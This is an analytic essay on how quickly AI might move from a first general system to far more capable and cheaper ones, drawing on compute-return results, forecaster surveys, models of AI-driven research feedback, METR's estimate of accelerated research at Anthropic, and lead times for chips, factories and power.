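In o3's published results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, each doubling of the computing added only about 1.6 percentage points to its score, which is the kind of return Ozkural and Thorstad describe. A 172-fold increase in computing roughly halved its failures. If every halving took the same increase, ten of them would take more than 10²² times as much computing, which isn't feasible. Two results on one test can't establish a law, but they suggest that letting a fixed model think longer won't be enough to get far above human level.

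METR's comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is closer to real research, supports the same conclusion, since the AI agents ran out of improvements as their budgets grew. But the returns to computing look much better when developers can also retrain the model, as OpenAI had done by the time GPT-5.1 nearly matched o3's lower score at a small fraction of the cost.

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence from 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of the papers came with proof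 code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026), a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

This is mainly evidence of breadth. No mathematician knows enough to make progress on 372 separate research problems, and a model can work on all of them at once if there are enough chips. At three papers a year, one mathematician would need about 240 years to write 722 papers, though many of the papers may be minor.

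The model made no reported progress on the other 90% or so of the list. Those problems are harder on average, so ten attempts would succeed on fewer than the roughly 62% expected if every attempt had the same 9% chance on every problem. Running more copies of the same model is therefore a more reliable way to work on a wider range of problems than to make progress on the hardest ones.

Other results from the autumn also show depth. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central open problem in topology, in six papers dated December 4. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and PSI's system proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Mathematicians had known about these problems for years, and about the Riemann hypothesis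 since 1859. The steep rise in difficulty evidently didn't stop AI from solving problems that generations of experts could not.

It is harder to tell which route produced a given result. A proof might come from a better idea, from thousands of failed attempts, or from knowing two fields that few people study together. Even when a problem is solved with a single prompt, the amount of computing used is unclear, because one prompt can set off a very long chain of reasoning or start many agents.

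Experts who have seen the same results disagree about how much further AI can go. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a November 2026 blog post that he now felt a proof was not far off. His colleague Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), saw no good approach and didn't expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

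Mathematics is also close to the best case for extra computing, because a computer can check many of the answers and mathematicians don't have to wait for lab experiments. Models of the same period still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks. The performance delay is therefore likely to differ between fields. In parts of mathematics it may end before a first general system exists, while in fields that depend on slow experiments it could last for years afterwards.

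### What forecasters expect

Several surveys have asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to far better AI. The largest is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered, though only 282 of them got this question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within 30. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

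The median answers were 10% and 60%. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates, it reaches 50% after about 24 years. The answers have hardly changed since the first of these surveys, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024):

| Survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, most-cited researchers only | 5% | 50% |
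| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The figures for 2012–13 come from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent online copy of the older survey. Its criterion was slightly easier to meet, because machines had to greatly surpass every human in most professions, not all.

Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of what would follow stayed the same. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning implies that an earlier arrival would mean less spare hardware and a slower transition. The respondents either disagreed or, more probably, didn't connect the two questions.

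Mowshowitz objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that a 10% chance within two years makes no sense. He argued that a machine built so differently from a person wouldn't reach human level at everything at once, so by the time it was better than people at its worst task, it would already be vastly better at many others. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support him. A defender of the estimate could reply that the question asks about *all* professions, and that machines might improve slowly at the last few.

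Answers to these surveys depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version) reports a median date of 2047 for machines that can do all tasks, but 2116 for machines that can do all occupations, although the two are nearly the same. That 69-year difference is a good reason not to rely on the 24-year figure.

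People on the forecasting site Metaculus expect a much shorter interval. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), they predicted the number of months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. The median was 42.2 months when 283 people had answered, 32.6 months in October 2025, and 28.1 months in a 2026 copy of the question, with 357 forecasters. The middle half of the 2026 forecast runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. An earlier version put a 12% chance on more than 50 years.

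These forecasts start from an easier milestone than the first general system. In 2026 the site's median dates were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, a gap of 38 months. Adding the forecast 28 months to the date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. Different people answered the questions, and medians don't have to add up, but the result shows that the 28-month forecast is of little use for predicting the years after a first general system.

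None of these surveys measures how long an expensive first system would take to become cheap. The AI Impacts question starts from the point when machines are already cheaper than people, so it leaves out any earlier period when they are capable but unaffordable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a higher price. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If the first system to perform that well cost 50 times as much as people and its price fell 4.5-fold a year, it would qualify about a year and a half later. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it comes this century, but the panel did not estimate how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take.

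## Whether AI can shorten the delay by doing the research

The delay estimates so far are based on a pace of research that AI does not change. A first general system could change that pace through the feedback Shulman described, in which cheaper AI labour speeds up the search for further savings. The size of this effect depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on how much computing the research uses.

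### A loop that speeds up or fizzles out

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained the loop for Forethought with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power the researcher needs. After two months, the same hardware can run two copies. If the next halving takes three papers, the two copies finish them in a month and a half. As long as each halving takes only 50% more papers than the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and any number of halvings takes less than eight months in total.

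If each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, successive halvings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

Eth and Davidson use a single number, *r*, to tell the two cases apart. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. On fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency then takes

**2^(1/r − 1)**

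times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Software that makes AI more capable counts too, if it adds as much to AI's total output as doubling the number of copies would.

The table shows how long the loop would take if the first doubling took one month, a figure Eth and Davidson use as an illustration:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 64-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
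|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5.3 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 3.9 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.5 months | 2.7 months |

If developers used all of a 64-fold gain to lower running costs, the cost of a system that started at $10,000 an hour would fall to about $156, close to the hourly cost of a skilled person. Even if the loop is fizzling out, with an *r* of 0.7, that takes 14 months, compared with 2.8 years at the rates measured so far. The value of *r* matters much more for the thousandfold gains that the performance delay may require.

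A first doubling in one month assumes an enormous AI workforce, which an expensive system wouldn't provide. Forethought warned that the first systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. If the first doubling took six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is roughly the current pace, every time in the table would be six times as long. A thousandfold gain would take 20 months at an *r* of 2, and 27 years at 0.7.

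### What past research implies about r

Researchers can already estimate *r* from decades of human work on software. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For instance, in a broad study of algorithms, the typical one became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson did not trust that estimate much, since most programmers don't invent algorithms.

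Epoch AI made more careful estimates for several fields, which Eth and Davidson collected:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs for solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 |

Shulman guesses that each doubling takes 25% to 35% more effort than the last, which implies an *r* between 2.3 and 3.1, well above the figure for computer vision.

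Computer vision is the closest of these fields to modern AI, but its estimate is for the computing needed to train a system, while the loop depends on the computing needed to run one. Eth and Davidson thought the true figure for AI might be up to twice as high because several kinds of improvement multiply together, and perhaps twice as high again because the estimates leave out new abilities. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing was growing, whereas the loop has to run on fixed hardware.

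In the table, a thousandfold gain takes between about three months and 85 years if *r* is between 0.5 and 2. Eth and Davidson thought acceleration "at least decently likely". They also noted that developers may have been making the easy improvements each time computing reached a new scale, which they could not keep doing if hardware stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues later found this pattern in language models, where most of the gain from better methods appears only in large training runs. This is a reason to favour the lower half of the range for *r*.

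*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human level, because people were merely the first animals clever enough to do science, and today's AI needs far more computing to learn than a person does. They added that the earlier a system arrives, the more improvements will be left for it to find. Shulman and Sandberg had expected an early arrival to make the transition gradual, because hardware would be scarce, but the transition could still be sudden if software has enough room to improve.

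### More researchers, the same chips

The most important objection, which Aschenbrenner tried to answer, is that extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. A test of a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Economists usually describe this kind of problem with a production function whose *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on research labour and computing, the function is

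**output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Let labour, computing and output all start at 1, and keep computing fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and output approaches (½)^(−1), so output can at most double. At an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −¼, and the limit is (½)^(−4), or 16 times the starting output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
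|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

Small differences in elasticity greatly change how much AI could speed up research. At 0.5, a million AI researchers would speed it up little more than a few dozen good assistants would, while at 0.9 they could make decades of progress in a year.

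Whitfill and Wu (2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the spending of leading AI companies. If companies use much more computing per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing, the two are easy to substitute. In their main model, labour and computing were strong substitutes, so limited computing would not stop the loop. In their other model, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

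The two models give different results because they measure computing differently. The main one counts all the computing available for research. The other adjusts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models. If a company has ten times as many chips but its leading AI models take ten times as much computing to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Computing gets cheaper every year, but each experiment at the frontier gets more expensive, and companies have kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu also had little data, especially on wages and on how much computing each company used for research.

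Other writers assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which sets no limit on progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, so a thousandfold increase in labour would count as about 126 times as much research effort. The weight comes from labour's share of spending on research and development in general, where computing matters much less than it does at an AI company. Also, a spending share can show what a company would gain from 10% more researchers today, but not from 1,000 times as many.

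Forethought offers several reasons why a fixed supply of computing might be less of a problem. Better methods reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers can also learn a lot from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. A large AI workforce could also waste fewer experiments, as Aschenbrenner assumed.

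The first of these replies works only if useful experiments stay the same size, and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ in whether they assume this. The more hopeful model, which does, seems the better fit for making an existing system cheaper. The system's owners don't need ever larger AI models for that, and they can test many ways of cutting running costs on the finished system. The search for far better thinking is more likely to need experiments at full size.

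*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that high-quality data and human labour, as well as chips, may limit progress. Human labour would still be needed if AI can do only some parts of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research as many tasks that all have to be done. While some of them still need people, making AI cheaper helps less and less, and progress depends on AI learning to do the remaining tasks. A first general system would leave few such tasks, but it may still leave some if it matches people at only *most* intellectual work.

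Adding researchers also wouldn't get round the limit of about three 100-day training runs a year. Eth and Davidson suggested using part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut the length of a run to a third and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing. If the first run took 100 days and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of runs in sequence would fit into 300 days. Developers can also improve a finished model with shorter training or better surrounding software, so long runs would probably slow the loop without stopping it.

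### Twice the usual pace at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this figure. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing used for training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

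The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and models can be far behind on tasks without them, as Epoch AI found when it tested them on its own work.

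Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

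METR's guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in *training* computing did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that computing for *experiments* probably grew as well, since a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more chips. He used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

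**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

AI would have had to make Anthropic's research labour about 3.5 times as productive to double progress through labour alone. If research computing grew in step with labour, doubling both would have been enough. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration, and he thought this conclusion did not depend on the exact formula.

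If much of the speed-up came from extra chips, AI researchers will do less to shorten the delay when chips are scarce, which is when an expensive first general system would most need their work. It also means a company can speed up research by buying more computing for it, at least until chips run short.

Anthropic's code output is a much worse guide to the speed of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write more of it for less important purposes, and the rest of their work still takes just as long.

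Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

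Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That could happen if *r* is well above 1 and experiments have enough computing power. But we can't tell from a single doubling of the pace whether it will double again. The doubling could be the start of a compounding acceleration, or AI may have sped up researchers' easiest tasks and left them with the harder ones.

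Even a one-off doubling in the pace of progress would shorten the price delay considerably. Better methods have been cutting running costs about threefold a year. At twice that pace, costs would fall ninefold a year, or about 13-fold with better chips. A system that started at $10,000 an hour would reach $150 in 1.6 years instead of 2.8, and one that started at $2.5 million would take 3.7 years instead of 6.5. METR measured how fast models become more capable, though, so this assumes that AI helps just as much to make them cheaper.

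### Learning more from each experiment

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could help most by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The tested AI decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, ran the experiments for up to 40 hours on a single H100.

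Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford to work under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

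Doubling this kind of efficiency helps a project as much as running its experiments on a chip that is twice as fast. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. If that pace continued, models would be ten times as efficient as the experts about six months after Opus 5.5. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires roughly that improvement, but at the scale of a leading laboratory, where a mistake can waste thousands of chips.

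The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 15 months throughout, relative to the experts' results. The two findings are compatible because the efficiency measure covers only how soon a model matches the expert's result, so any improvement beyond that point doesn't affect it.

Progress on the tasks was also easier to measure than in most research, because the models got a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts always had the score. But a developer trying to improve a general system's judgement wouldn't have a reliable score either.

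A classifier found no entirely new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted published methods. The experts did not invent anything by this standard either, so the lack of invention may be due more to the limit of 40 hours on one chip than to a difference between people and AI. The experts had some better habits. The strongest of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

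TasteVal gives the models a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a worthwhile one. Anthropic came closer to testing this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. If AI remains weak at this, people will have to keep directing the research, and they might not be able to keep up with a very large AI workforce.

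### Chips, factories and power

AI can also work on hardware. Research on chips has historically brought even larger gains than research on software. Davidson estimated that each doubling of the total spent on research halved the price of computing about five times for graphics chips, and about seven times for computing hardware as a whole. But unlike a new algorithm, a new chip has to go through several slow stages before anyone can use it.

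| Stage | Usual time | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Two to three years | Most of the design and checking | Tests on real chips |
| Making the first chips | Four to six months | Errors that force a second attempt | Hundreds of manufacturing steps in sequence |
| Building a chip factory | Two to four years | Planning, permits and fine-tuning production | Construction and delivery of machines |
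| Building a large data centre | About two years | Planning and scheduling | Construction, cooling and electrical equipment |
| Connecting new power | One to five years or more | Grid studies and paperwork | Turbines, transformers and power lines |

Chip design is the easiest stage to speed up. It is mostly done on computers, and engineers spend much of it checking that the chip will do what they intended, which has clear right and wrong answers. Since 2020, Google has used AI to arrange some of the blocks of circuits on its TPU chips. The AI takes hours to do what might take engineers weeks or months. With enough AIs working as engineers, a company might cut two or three years of design to a few months.

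An AI that designed a better chip would then have to wait for a factory to make it. Building an advanced chip layer by layer takes about three months or more, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. More intelligence can't shorten this much, because each layer has to go on top of the one before. Better simulation could still save months by catching faults before production, when they cost far less to fix.

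A new design that suits existing factories could spread quickly after that. If the world's stock of AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it at any time comes from chips less than a year old. Most of the computing in use could therefore come from the new design within about a year of the start of mass production.

Making many more chips takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production there at the end of 2024. Its first factory in Japan took less than three years. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. ASML and its suppliers would have to expand before they could fill a surge in orders. AI could help them plan, but it would need capable robots to take over much of the physical work.

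Builders can put up data centres faster by taking shortcuts. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, using on-site gas turbines because the grid connection wasn't ready. That is harder to repeat on a larger scale. By 2025, makers of large gas turbines were quoting waits of several years, and American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating normally. AI could help with the studies and permits that take up part of that time, if the authorities allowed it, but the rest depends on equipment and construction crews.

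These waits, like any shortage of chips, mainly lengthen the numbers delay. Better methods and chip designs can still lower the price of a copy in the meantime.

Suppose the software loop stopped early, when the system cost $10,000 an hour to run. Suppose too that AI cut the time for a new generation of chips to eight months, three for design and five for production, and that each generation halved both the price of computing and the energy it uses. The system would need about six generations, or four years, to cost as little as a skilled person. At the present rate of improvement in chips, it would take more than ten years.
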